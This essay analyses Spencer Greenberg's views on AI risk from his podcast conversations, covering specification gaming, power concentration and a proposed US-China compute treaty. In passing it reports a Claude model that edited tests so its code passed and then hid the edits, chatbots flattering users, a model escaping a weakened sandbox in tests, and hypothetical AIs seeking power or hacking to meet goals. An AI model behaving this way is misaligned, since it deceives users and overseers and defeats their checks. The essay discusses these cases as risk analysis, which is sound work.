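# Spencer Greenberg's public views on AI risk and AI safety

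## His background in machine learning and where he has spoken about AI

Spencer Greenberg is a mathematician and entrepreneur who trained in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He founded ClearerThinking.org, a website of free tools for making better decisions, and hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he has interviewed many people who worry that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. His own opinions on that risk are scattered among his questions, so it takes some care to work out what he thinks.

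### Education and career

Greenberg earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics from Columbia University's engineering school, with a minor in computer science. In 2005, at 22, he co-founded Rebellion Research, a New York hedge fund that applied machine learning to the stock market. He was both its chief executive and its chief software architect, according to *Spencer Greenberg*, a profile by TIGER 21, a network of wealthy investors.

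While running the fund, he worked towards a doctorate at New York University. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Spencer Greenberg* page dates the degree to 2016 and lists his dissertation, *Machine Learning at Extremes*, and his advisers, Esteban Tabak and Mehryar Mohri. Since then he has worked largely in psychology. He founded Spark Wave, which, according to Foresight Institute's *Spencer Greenberg*, conducts psychology research and builds products in that field.

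### Two papers

Greenberg wrote one of his papers, on the mathematics of machine learning, with Mohri and four others. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) examines how far you can trust a model's score on its training data as a guide to its score on new data. Most mathematical guarantees of this kind assume that the engineer fixes the set of candidate models before seeing any data. But engineers often use the training data to decide how to rescale or transform the inputs, then fit a model to the same data, and the standard guarantees then no longer directly apply.

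Foster and colleagues split the process in two. The sample $S$ first determines a set of candidates, $\mathcal{H}_S$, and the algorithm then picks one model $h$ out of that set. They call the first stage $\beta$-stable if swapping a single data point barely moves the set: every model in the old set must have a partner in the new one whose loss (its penalty for error) differs by at most $\beta$ on every possible example. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ examples, every candidate satisfies

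$$R(h) \le \widehat{R}_S(h) + 2\mathfrak{R} + (1+2\beta m)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the expected loss on new data, $\widehat{R}_S(h)$ is the loss on the sample, and $\mathfrak{R}$ measures, roughly, how easily the candidate sets can fit pure noise. If $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, the last term goes to zero as the sample grows. With $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to the classical guarantee for a fixed set.

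The result covers common practices such as distillation and bagging. In distillation, engineers train a large, complex model and then choose a simpler one that stays close to it. In bagging, they train many models on random subsamples and average the predictions. With bagging, the gap between performance on training data and on new data closes as the sample grows, even if the underlying algorithm is unstable, provided the subsamples are small and numerous enough.

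The other paper comes out of his psychology work. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI can guess the correlation between people's answers to two personality questions. For example, a correlation shows whether people who agree with "I seek to influence others" also tend to agree with "I love a good fight", and how strongly, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had the measured value for 249 such pairs.

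They recruited 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science, and gave each person 30 randomly chosen pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two of the most advanced chatbots of the time, guessed every pair three times. PersonalityMap, a specialised neural network that Spark Wave had trained on about 992,000 other pairs, guessed each one once.

| Who guessed | Average error, taken singly | Correlation with the truth, using median guesses | Right category, out of 249 |
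|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 | 196 |
| Academic experts | 0.20 | 0.90 | 193 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 | 183 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 | 184 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 | 203 |

GPT-4o had a lower average error than about 70% of the individual experts, Claude 3 Opus than about 95%, and PersonalityMap than all of them. But when the team took the median human guess for each pair, the experts' errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of PersonalityMap and Claude 3 Opus, and both groups of people tracked the true correlations more closely than either chatbot did. On the crudest test, which sorted pairs as negative, near zero or positive, the differences could easily be due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the chatbots were better at estimating how large such correlations usually are, while people in aggregate were better at judging which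 pairs are more strongly related than others.

This result has several limitations. Greenberg and a co-author created PersonalityMap, the system that performed best, and they declare this conflict of interest. The chatbots may have been trained on the survey data, and nobody paid the human participants for accuracy. At one point the authors write that PersonalityMap outperformed even the pooled experts, but their own test of the errors does not support this (p = 0.444). Both chatbots also date from the first half of 2024, so the scores don't measure what AI can do now.

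### What the training equips him to judge

Greenberg understands how AI companies build their systems well enough to explain it without a guest's help. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he talked to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent years on technical research into AI safety. Greenberg described the stages of training himself. A network first learns to predict the next word. Engineers then tune it on examples of good answers. People rate pairs of its outputs, and a second model learns to predict those ratings and helps steer the first. Finally, engineers add a written instruction called the system prompt.

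The theory paper is of limited help with AI risk. Its guarantee applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, and it assumes that the loss measures what people want. Fears about advanced AI tend to concern cases where those two assumptions fail. Soares argued that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has far more options, much as a taste for sugar served early humans well but stopped doing so once their descendants could make Oreos. A bound on ordinary prediction error neither supports nor weakens that argument.

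Neither paper deals with when superhuman AI might arrive or whether governments could agree to restrain it. On those questions Greenberg is a generalist with unusually good mathematics. A generalist's judgment probably counts for more here than it would in cardiology, because no established science covers these questions. Soares conceded to him that the field has no meaningful statistics like those climate scientists can offer. Greenberg's experience of making predictions for money and his long interest in errors of reasoning may help him more here than his doctorate.

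### From 2011 to 2026

Greenberg was speaking publicly about AI by September 2011, when he was a guest on Singularity 1 on 1. The interview show is about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee. Danaylov (2011), in *Spencer Greenberg*, lists the topics as Rebellion's approach to investing, whether AI can cope with unpredictable events, human biases, and Greenberg's take on the singularity "and our chances of surviving it". The write-up doesn't include Greenberg's answers, so it shows that he was interested in the subject by then but not what he thought about it.

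Greenberg began recording podcast conversations in August 2020. In *curated conversations with brilliant effective altruists*, a post for a community that tries to work out how to do the most good, he explained that each guest brings four or five ideas and that the aim is a discussion "rather than an interview". In March 2021, he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence in Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021). Two months later he released *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), with Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining the technical problems in AI safety.

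By June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the question had become more urgent, and he put it to Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). That December, he talked to the writer Darren McKee about dangers nobody has yet imagined in *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). In 2024, he discussed slowing AI development with Kat Woods in *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024) and spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024). That August, he also went through categories of AI risk with his producer, Josh Castle, in a *Bonus episode for supporters!* (2024). Unusually, it had no outside guest whose case he needed to draw out.

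Later episodes also covered politics and economics. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discussed the competition between the United States and China in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025). In July 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre discussed whether a system can be both autonomous and controllable in *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), and Soares appeared in October. Play Podcasts' *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* lists two episodes from early 2026 on more immediate topics, one on AI co-workers and one on jobs. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, appeared in May 2026 in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), which covered, among other topics, who would hold power over such systems.

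### The terms they use

Miles explained the difference between narrow and general AI to Greenberg's listeners in 2021. A narrow system such as AlphaGo plays the board game Go far better than any person, but it can only play Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can, and superintelligence is better than any human at essentially all of them. The boundaries are blurry, and Soares told Greenberg that whether ChatGPT already counts as AGI depends on the definition.

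Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Greenberg told Miles that it matters more as systems improve, comparing it to steering a car. A driver who steers badly at five miles an hour will probably do little harm, but at 150 the steering has to be superb. Alignment can fail through specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the objective as written but doesn't do what its author wanted. Greenberg gave Soares the example of a program that was told to collect points in a racing game and went in circles exploiting a glitch. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources. Greenberg's example was a system that sets out to answer a scientific question and starts gathering the resources it needs for its studies, though nobody told it to.

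P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Concentration of power is the danger that whoever controls very capable AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies need to train and run AI systems.

### Telling his views from his questions

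When Greenberg describes a view in a transcript, he may be summarizing an argument rather than giving his own opinion. Early in the Soares episode of Clearer Thinking, for example, he says that we are creating things with minds, and that if they are powerful and lack good intentions towards us, they might kill us. He was checking his understanding, since he introduces this as the outline of the argument and ends by asking Soares whether he has the gist right. Soares says he has, then makes the claim stronger.

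Later Greenberg passes on a reply he got when he asked people what they would put to Soares. The person objected that climate scientists crunch data and build models, while people who warn about AI make hand-wavy theoretical arguments, and asked, "How am I going to take that seriously?" The "I" is the person who replied, so a first-person pronoun alone doesn't show that Greenberg is giving his own view.

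Greenberg is describing his own puzzlement and past belief when he begins "One thing that confuses me about AI" and says that ten years ago he would have thought today's mix of brilliance and stupidity impossible. Nobody else's argument depends on the remark. The driving analogy is also his own, since he introduced it to Miles as an example he sometimes uses.

In some passages, it is hard to tell whether Greenberg is giving his own view. He twice presses Soares on the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5, first as something "some people might say" and then as something "you might think". In the second version, he says there is "no question" that companies have made huge progress in controlling these systems. He probably believes that, but it is unclear whether he also believes the conclusion he draws from it, that companies are on course to solve the problem.

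A claim counts as Greenberg's when he makes it in his own voice and it does more than set up the guest's reply. Summaries, objections he relays from others, and points he attributes to a hypothetical doubter don't count. Mixed cases should be described as "probably" his view.

His choice of guests is weaker evidence still of his own views. Many of those he has invited to talk about AI are alarmed by it, but in Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), he explained that he looks for ideas worth discussing, whether or not they are correct. He added that he would not let a guest promote an idea he thought harmful to spread, unless he meant to debate it. Inviting someone to argue for slowing AI therefore suggests that he thinks the case deserves a hearing. His failure to object to a claim is even weaker evidence that he agrees with it. In the same episode, he recalled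 nodding politely at a party while a woman described her astrology practice, which he did not believe in, before he asked whether she would want to know if it didn't work.

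## How dangerous he thinks advanced AI is, and how sure he is

Greenberg thinks advanced AI could plausibly do catastrophic harm, and that nobody can be sure such systems are far off. He is much vaguer about how likely a catastrophe is, and never gives a probability in five long conversations about AI between 2021 and 2026.

### One objective, many solutions

Much of his concern comes from specification gaming. On Clearer Thinking, he described to Soares a racing-game program that went in circles instead of driving the course. He thought this happened largely because a problem usually has many solutions, and training may find one the programmer didn't intend. The wrong solution also scores well, so someone has to watch what the program does to catch the mistake.

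He was careful not to overstate this. The cases he had seen were mostly simple tasks such as games, and he asked Soares whether the problem was worse for a chatbot. Soares replied that programmers can choose an objective whose consequences they will regret, but that the problem with today's chatbots is mostly that they pursue something other than what their makers intended. One of his examples was chatbots that encourage a user's psychotic delusions. Greenberg suggested a simpler explanation, that the chatbot might be doing exactly what training rewarded, which is winning the user's approval. Soares conceded that the line between the two problems is blurry, since a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the chatbot helped the user or flattered them. The difference matters because writing a better objective would help if the old one was badly chosen, but not if training fails to instil whatever objective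 you write.

Greenberg had already discussed possible fixes with Miles on Clearer Thinking in 2021. They imagined an AI told to maximize a bank balance. Greenberg, who had run a hedge fund, thought a trading system would be a realistic example. An AI with this goal might break the law, hack the bank's records, or take out a huge loan, leaving a debt that cancels the gain. A human employee would know, without being told, that these were unacceptable.

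Greenberg then asked about a cap, under which the AI gets no credit for anything beyond a million dollars. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, would be $U(x)=\min(x,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$ for a balance of $x$ dollars. Miles pointed out that the AI could never be certain it had reached a million. If a plan reaches the million with probability $p$ and otherwise earns nothing, its expected utility is $p \times 1{,}000{,}000$, so any increase in $p$ is an improvement. The AI might therefore aim for a billion to leave a safety margin, or keep building equipment to recheck the balance. Greenberg agreed that anything that cared about only one goal would behave like this. The argument depends on that condition, and Miles himself said that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like such a maximizer.

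They also considered training an AI to predict what people want, confining it to answering questions, penalizing it for changing its surroundings, and setting a second AI to watch it, but each idea ran into problems. Greenberg compared the task to designing a perpetual motion machine, or to proving a theorem that has resisted proof for a century. The theorem is the fairer comparison, since a law of physics rules out perpetual motion and no known law rules out safe AI. Greenberg also pointed out that altruistic people have general intelligence and that the world needs no protection from them.

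By July 2025 he was also asking what the right objective for an AI would be. He discussed this with Gabriel Alfour, who founded an AI safety company with Leahy, in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). Greenberg's team had built a test to help people work out their intrinsic values, but he said it was definitely not accurate enough for an AI to run someone's life based on the results. He thought that even with perfect measurements, nobody knows how to combine a religious believer's values with an atheist's. He was surprised at how little interest he had seen in studying human values as a way to make AI safe.

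### From a bad objective to a catastrophe

Greenberg told Leahy on Clearer Thinking in June 2023 that a trading program that cheats is a long way from the end of the world. He suggested how one might lead to the other. A system told to make money could work out that it would make far more with more power, and so concentrate on gaining power until nothing could stop it.

He broke this into steps to make it easier to judge. He asked whether a thousand AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could make a billion dollars, whether they could use the money to create another hundred thousand like themselves, and whether those could build an army of drones. He found each step plausible and was struck by how quickly the steps escalated.

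Even if each of the three steps had an 80% chance, given the one before, all three would happen only about half the time. The questions also cover only what such systems could do, not whether they would do it. Greenberg himself told Leahy that any specific account of how the world ends is very unlikely to be true. Six months later, he told McKee on Clearer Thinking that critics can fairly attack a vivid example, although people struggle to imagine the danger without one. The chain is probably best taken as a reason to think there is no obvious barrier between making money and gaining dangerous amounts of power.

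Leahy compared humans, who rarely go to such lengths, to wind-up toys that pursue a goal for a while and then stop. Greenberg thought their restraint had more to do with competing drives. People want to save energy, protect their children and be happy, and these wants keep one another in check, so most people wouldn't murder a stranger for money. Leahy replied that nobody knows how to build such restraints into a machine. When Leahy claimed that we have "no idea" how neural networks work, Greenberg called it a bit of an exaggeration, and Leahy changed this to "basically no idea".

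He has been more confident about smaller harms. When Leahy described AutoGPT, a program that ran the language model GPT-4 in a loop so it could pursue a goal by itself, Greenberg said it seemed "just a matter of time till this does something awful", and imagined it emailing real people. Two years later, he told Alfour on Clearer Thinking that he expected more shocking misbehaviour once people gave AI agents access to their bank and trading accounts. He hoped this would make people think differently about AI. Alfour doubted it, saying people would stop using agents for tasks the agents visibly got wrong, and companies would blame users for the remaining failures.

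### Skills nobody asked for

On Clearer Thinking in May 2026, Greenberg told Bourgon that some people doubt superintelligence would bring much power, since the cleverest people don't run the world. He later gave his own answer to this objection. People who do well on one kind of thinking task, such as maths problems, tend to do well on others, such as spelling or memory. But the best marketers don't necessarily have very high IQs, so in humans persuasion seems to be a separate ability. He argued that this needn't be true of AI, because a general-purpose learning algorithm can improve at any task for which its makers can supply training data, which makes learning to persuade much like learning to solve IQ problems.

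A computer can mark millions of arithmetic answers in a moment, but finding out whether a message changed someone's mind takes a real person and some time. Companies whose chatbots talk to huge numbers of people can probably gather that feedback, so the need for it may only slow AI's progress at persuasion. Still, the argument shows at most that AI can learn to persuade, not how far it could surpass the best human persuaders.

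Greenberg then described a recent paper, which he didn't name, in which researchers looked for emotions inside AI models. By his account, they found parts of the network that seem to model particular emotions. One part became active when the model processed a story about anger, and another when it processed something disgusting. When the researchers intervened on these parts, the model's behaviour changed. Nobody had deliberately built these parts. A model that predicts how a story continues needs some way to track whether a character is angry, and Greenberg thought this might be the beginning of emotional intelligence. He didn't claim that the models feel emotions.

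The finding could also be mildly reassuring, because if researchers can locate such a part and change the model's behaviour through it, they have some understanding of what goes on inside. Bourgon was less impressed and said that we can see correlations but still don't understand how the systems do it.

Abilities that arise as by-products can also be uneven, which surprised Greenberg. In October 2025, he told Soares on Clearer Thinking that ten years earlier he wouldn't have thought a system as general as ChatGPT could fail at basic tasks that a 14-year-old can do while being superhuman at perhaps hundreds of others. Soares had been surprised too, and guessed that these systems combine shallow pieces of thinking with an enormous amount of practice. He also said that they still couldn't manage the harder kinds of mathematical reasoning. That was out of date by May 2026, when an internal OpenAI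 model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

Greenberg used to assume that AI would achieve generality and all-round superhuman ability at the same time. That assumption proved wrong, which could support either side of the argument about risk. Very capable systems may turn out to lack something that would make them dangerous, or their remaining gaps may close as suddenly as the one in mathematics did.

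### How soon it could happen

Greenberg told McKee on Clearer Thinking that when people new to the subject ask for his opinion, he first asks them to imagine an AI that does a job as well as 99% of the people who do it, and to consider what would follow. He asks later whether that is ten, a hundred or a thousand years away. Someone who thinks AGI is distant can therefore still agree with him about what it would do.

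His clearest statement about timing came in October 2025, when he told Soares on Clearer Thinking that even people who expect AGI to take 100 years can hardly be confident that it won't take 10 or 20. This is a claim about how confident anyone can be, not a prediction that AGI will come soon, and a simple model shows why it is reasonable. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within 100 years, and that the chance is the same in every year until it arrives, then the probability that it arrives within $t$ years is $1 - 2^{-t/100}$, which is about 7% for 10 years and 13% for 20. Much lower figures would require a specific reason to think AGI is less likely in the early years, such as a known obstacle that will take decades to overcome.

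Greenberg told Soares that no single metric of intelligence would let you plot AI's progress over the past 30 years and extend the line into the future, although AI is getting smarter by any reasonable metric. He had also told McKee that he worried about sudden jumps in what AI can do. Developers trained models to imitate text from the internet, then discovered that the models could do simple maths and write some code, which nobody had thought to test for. He feared that tests which worked on one generation of models might give no warning about the next.

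Greenberg knows that predictions of doom have a poor record. When he raised this with Leahy on Clearer Thinking, Leahy said that people who dismiss a warning because earlier ones failed will be wrong when the danger is real. Greenberg answered that they will be right many times before that, but then undercut his own point with the example of a chicken that predicts each day that the farmer won't slaughter it and is right until the day he does.

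### Probabilities

In his conversations with Miles, Leahy, Alfour, Soares and Bourgon, Greenberg gives neither a p(doom) nor a date by which he expects AGI. He may have given figures in his own writing or on other people's shows.

Two of his guests on Clearer Thinking were more forthcoming. Soares told him that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like today's methods, would be "a death sentence". In May 2026, Greenberg asked Bourgon whether disaster was almost certain if we build sufficiently intelligent systems. Bourgon's estimate varied from day to day, from about a 25% chance that things go really badly to 75% or more. Bourgon considered even 25% unacceptable, and wouldn't want to board a plane with that chance of crashing.

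Both estimates are conditional on somebody building advanced AI, so they aren't forecasts of extinction. Someone who sees a 60% chance that superintelligence is built this century, and a 50% chance of disaster if it is, should put the chance of disaster from it this century at 30%. People often quote such figures without saying whether they mean the conditional chance or the overall one.

No one can check the figures against a track record. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Greenberg said something similar to McKee on Clearer Thinking in 2023, comparing AI to nuclear war, where there have been too few incidents to build a good statistical model. He thought you could model how fast chips improve or how quickly spending grows, but that the things that matter most might be harder to capture. This could be why he doesn't offer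 a number, though he never says so. There is also no reason to assume his estimate falls between his guests', since it might be well below all of theirs.

### Is control improving?

The most important disagreement in these conversations is over what it means that newer models behave better. In July 2025, Greenberg told Alfour on Clearer Thinking that language models were much better at doing what users wanted than a year earlier. Alfour replied that developers were correcting the faults they could see. Once a model passes every test anyone has thought of, nobody can tell whether it is aligned.

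Three months later, on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Greenberg admitted that some failures were horrendous but pressed Soares on whether the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should give us hope.

Soares answered with an analogy from evolution. Someone watching early humans might wonder whether they care about having as many descendants as possible, or about other things that happen to lead to descendants. On both theories, cleverer humans will have more children, so the observer can only tell the theories apart much later, when people invent birth control. Similarly, an AI that cares about the right things and one with strange drives that overlap with the right things will both behave well in training. Soares concluded that good behaviour in training is not evidence either way.

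Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the claim precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right goals}\mid\text{good behaviour})}{P(\text{strange drives}\mid\text{good behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{right goals})}{P(\text{strange drives})}\times\frac{P(\text{good behaviour}\mid\text{right goals})}{P(\text{good behaviour}\mid\text{strange drives})}$$

If both theories predict good behaviour equally strongly, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Soares is probably right that the fraction is near 1 for situations close to the training data.

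But Soares also treats the bizarre failures as evidence of strange drives, which makes Greenberg's objection stronger than Soares allowed. If failures make strange drives more likely, then an absence of failures must make them less likely, at least a little. A steady fall in failures from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should therefore be some evidence against strange drives. How strong that evidence is depends on why the failures fell. If developers trained the models specifically to avoid those failures, both theories predict the improvement, so it doesn't favor either one. If models also began to behave better in situations nobody had trained them for, that would be real evidence that control is improving.

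Failures that persist despite attempts to remove them are evidence for the opposite view. Soares recalled a Claude model that edited the tests its code was supposed to pass. When a user objected, the model apologized, then did it again and hid the edits better. The concealment suggests that the model had some representation of what the user wanted, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the cheating.

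Greenberg had given Alfour a subtler example on Clearer Thinking. A chatbot may infer from a leading question which answer the user wants and give it, while giving the opposite answer to someone who leans the other way. He called this "essentially bullshitting you". A process that relies on complaints could easily miss this, because each user gets an answer they like.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported that its newest model reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox far less often in tests than an earlier model had. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Developers seem to be getting better at controlling what models do in tests, as Greenberg said, but it is getting harder to check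 whether the tests can be trusted.

Greenberg didn't tell Soares whether the reply had persuaded him. He responded to a remark about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, and brought up the racing game. If anything, that example supports Soares's argument.

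## Who would control powerful AI, and whether it can be slowed

Greenberg thinks advanced AI would be dangerous even if its makers knew how to control it, because it would give so much power to whoever was in charge. He discussed that scenario with Bourgon on Clearer Thinking in May 2026 and said of such systems, "I still don't feel very good about them". Bourgon had mentioned this danger earlier in the conversation, but Greenberg presented it as his own worry.

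### Guns, swords and hired staff

Greenberg thought it at least plausible that a superintelligence could invent technology that gave its owner an advantage as decisive as guns against swords. If rivals were only a few months behind, though, they might soon have similar technology.

In *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a Clearer Thinking conversation with Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, Greenberg suggested why a short lead could matter. He imagined a company running a million copies of the computing pioneer Alan Turing at a thousand times human speed. A three-month lead would then amount to 250 years of thought, although physical experiments would still take time.

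Greenberg's other comparison, which doesn't depend on new weapons, is with a billionaire. He told Bourgon on Clearer Thinking that a billionaire can already shape the world by hiring people, but has no data centre full of a million geniuses who do exactly what they're told for as long as they're told. Human staff can refuse, resign or talk to the press, and even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might do the same. Greenberg had described a small version of this in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), in which a government that now pays people to spread propaganda online could instead run millions of bots, each with its own personality.

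Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was less worried than Greenberg that one person might use AI to take over the world. When Greenberg asked him about this on Clearer Thinking in July 2025, he doubted that a system could be that powerful and still obey its owner. He argued that an AI running a thousand times faster than its owner's mind would wait the equivalent of hours or days for each answer, so it would end up making most decisions itself. This is a good objection to the guns comparison, but it doesn't refute the point about staff, since a ruler can oppress one country without overpowering the rest. Aguirre himself feared AI surveillance because AI could replace the tens of millions of people needed to watch 100 million others closely.

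Bourgon agreed with Greenberg that controlling AI wouldn't be enough, and separated several problems: making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, being able to check that it does, knowing which values to give it, settling who decides what to do with it, and stopping others from building a dangerous one. Greenberg had raised the problem of values on Clearer Thinking in 2024 with Woods, who runs an AI safety charity. He said that people agree on what a utopia shouldn't contain but much less on what it should. Progress on making AI do what its developers intend could make the question of who decides more urgent, because AI gives people power only if they can steer it.

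Greenberg told Meindertsma on Clearer Thinking that the proposed remedy of giving everyone their own superintelligence seemed "very, very unstable". If everyone had an AI that beat 99% of people at 99% of tasks, someone would eventually use theirs to hack, manipulate or seize control. He could imagine it being stable only if people knew how to constrain every copy extremely well. He therefore sees danger whether one person or everybody owns such a system, which gives him a reason to care about slowing AI even if engineers solve alignment. He also said he was worried that AI would do "tremendous damage to society", though he was extremely uncertain when.

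### Precedents for restraint

Greenberg doesn't accept that technology always advances. When Soares argued on Clearer Thinking in October 2025 that humanity could back away from superintelligence, Greenberg added, "We even managed to stop supersonic flight, and that wasn't even dangerous." Seven months later, he told Bourgon there was a pretty good argument that governments had slowed nuclear power to a crawl.

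Both examples show that governments can hold back a useful technology for decades, but they may not choose the right ones. Soares and Bourgon both think slowing nuclear power was a mistake. Countries also had much less incentive to abandon restraint than they do with AI. No country expected supersonic passenger flight to help it dominate the world, whereas Greenberg thinks AI might offer that kind of power.

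When Woods told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the main competitors already agreed, since each said it would stop if the others did, he asked whether they really wanted to stop or just didn't want anyone to get ahead of them. An agreement mostly needs a way for them to check on each other if each would rather have everyone stop than win the race, but it also needs penalties if each would most like to carry on while the others stop.

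### The agreement between the United States and China

On Clearer Thinking in May 2026, Bourgon told Greenberg about MIRI's draft agreement, which the United States and China would sign first before bringing in their allies. They would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, a level companies had already passed, monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and stop some kinds of research. Anyone who linked up computing power equal to 16 or more H100s, a type of data-centre AI chip, would have to register it. Greenberg checked whether people could keep using existing models, and Bourgon said they could.

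The draft targets chips because so few companies can make them. Bourgon said that three companies design the chips in these data centres, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines TSMC needs.

Greenberg asked how easily a country could cheat. By a rough calculation, 15 H100s, just under the registration limit, would take about 19 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and more than five years to reach $10^{24}$, if each performs about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second in practice. A small hidden cluster could therefore escape the monitoring rules but would struggle to break the main ban, so a country would need many more chips to cheat seriously.

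Bourgon said inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting data centres and monitoring what the chips do, but these wouldn't let them distinguish finely between permitted and forbidden work. Later, chips could report their location and stop working unless someone renewed their licence every month or so. Greenberg asked whether manufacturers could build this into all new chips, since so few companies make them. Bourgon said most of the hardware already exists, and the hard part is preventing owners from tampering with it.

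Greenberg also asked what negotiators could learn from nuclear inspections. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the START arms treaty. These inspections let a country that suspects cheating demand a visit. When Greenberg asked where the nuclear comparison fails, Bourgon said that after two cities were destroyed, everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons also offered far less economic benefit.

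How good the inspectors must be depends on what a cheat hopes to win. Suppose a country gains $G$ if it secretly builds a superintelligence and loses $L$ if inspectors catch it first, which happens with probability $q$. Cheating pays on average when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the prize is nine times as large as the penalty, inspectors need to catch at least 90% of cheats. Greenberg fears that a controllable superintelligence would bring enormous power, which implies a very large $G$ and so a very demanding treaty. Bourgon's view makes the problem easier, because a superintelligence that escapes control is not a prize. He said that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control." An agreement is therefore most likely to hold if leaders on both sides believe they couldn't control what they built.

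Better algorithms will also weaken any limit on computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what takes about $10^{27}$ today. The ban on some research would slow this down, but research is far harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. Bourgon accepts that the agreement is a stopgap and hopes it would gain 10 or 20 years.

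Bourgon would start with a smaller step, in which both countries agree not to let companies openly release models with dangerous skills, such as expert hacking. Inspectors could check this easily because an open release is public. Greenberg called it "a nice feature" of this approach that countries could find early wins and build on them. He was praising the order of the steps, not necessarily the final ban. Both countries suffer from hackers, but a country that is ahead in AI has more to lose by stopping, so an early win might be weak evidence that they would agree to the harder steps. Bourgon also doubted there was time to build up slowly.

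On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg had also asked Soares about countries that refuse to join. Soares said other governments should try diplomacy first and, if that failed, sabotage by special forces. Greenberg observed that this meant treating AI like a rogue nuclear programme, but didn't say whether he would support it.

### The case against slowing

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg presented Bourgon with an argument critics make against a pause. If AI turns out not to be very powerful, it won't end the world, so there's no need for a pause. If it does turn out to be very powerful, a pause might deny people a superintelligent doctor in every pocket, a scientist that cures most diseases and a tutor for every child. Greenberg attributed the argument to "some people" and, after Bourgon replied, moved on without answering it himself.

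Delaying advanced AI could lead to a huge number of deaths. If the technology would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many people as it killed, on average, given a population of 8 billion. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by nearly 4 points. Bourgon, whose lowest estimate of disaster is about 25%, could accept either delay if he thought the time would be well used. Someone who puts the risk at 1% couldn't justify the longer delay on these figures unless they also counted future generations.

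Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and has invested in AI companies, argued for developing AI quickly in his 2023 conversation with Greenberg on Clearer Thinking. He said that billions of people lack a good doctor or teacher, so every month of delay causes suffering. He added that larger models had so far been easier to align, and that a pause would hold back careful developers while careless ones continued.

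Greenberg agreed that a personal tutor for every student would be amazing, but worried that people who always rely on AI might never learn the basics. He also questioned who would gain. If a factory replaces its workers with a robot and hires technicians to maintain it, its wage bill might stay the same while many people lose low-paid jobs and a few get well-paid ones. These are reasons to manage AI's benefits better, but they don't show that little would be lost by delaying it.

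Greenberg had a stronger reply to the claim that larger models are easier to align. Even if they are, he said, their failures become more dangerous. A chatbot that gives out a recipe for napalm adds little to what a search engine offers, but a more capable one could help someone fix problems with a bomb, and a still more capable one could order the ingredients and hide what they were for. If failures become ten times rarer but a hundred times more damaging, the expected harm (the chance of a failure multiplied by its damage) rises tenfold. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry was AI in the hands of bad actors.

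Hoffman wanted the best models to stay on company servers, where staff could watch for misuse. Greenberg agreed that this was safer but doubted it would be enough, because he expected freely downloadable models to lag by perhaps a year. Hoffman accepted this and hoped that defenders with better models would stay ahead. Greenberg answered that if Facebook blocked AI-written scams, the scammers might move to text messages.

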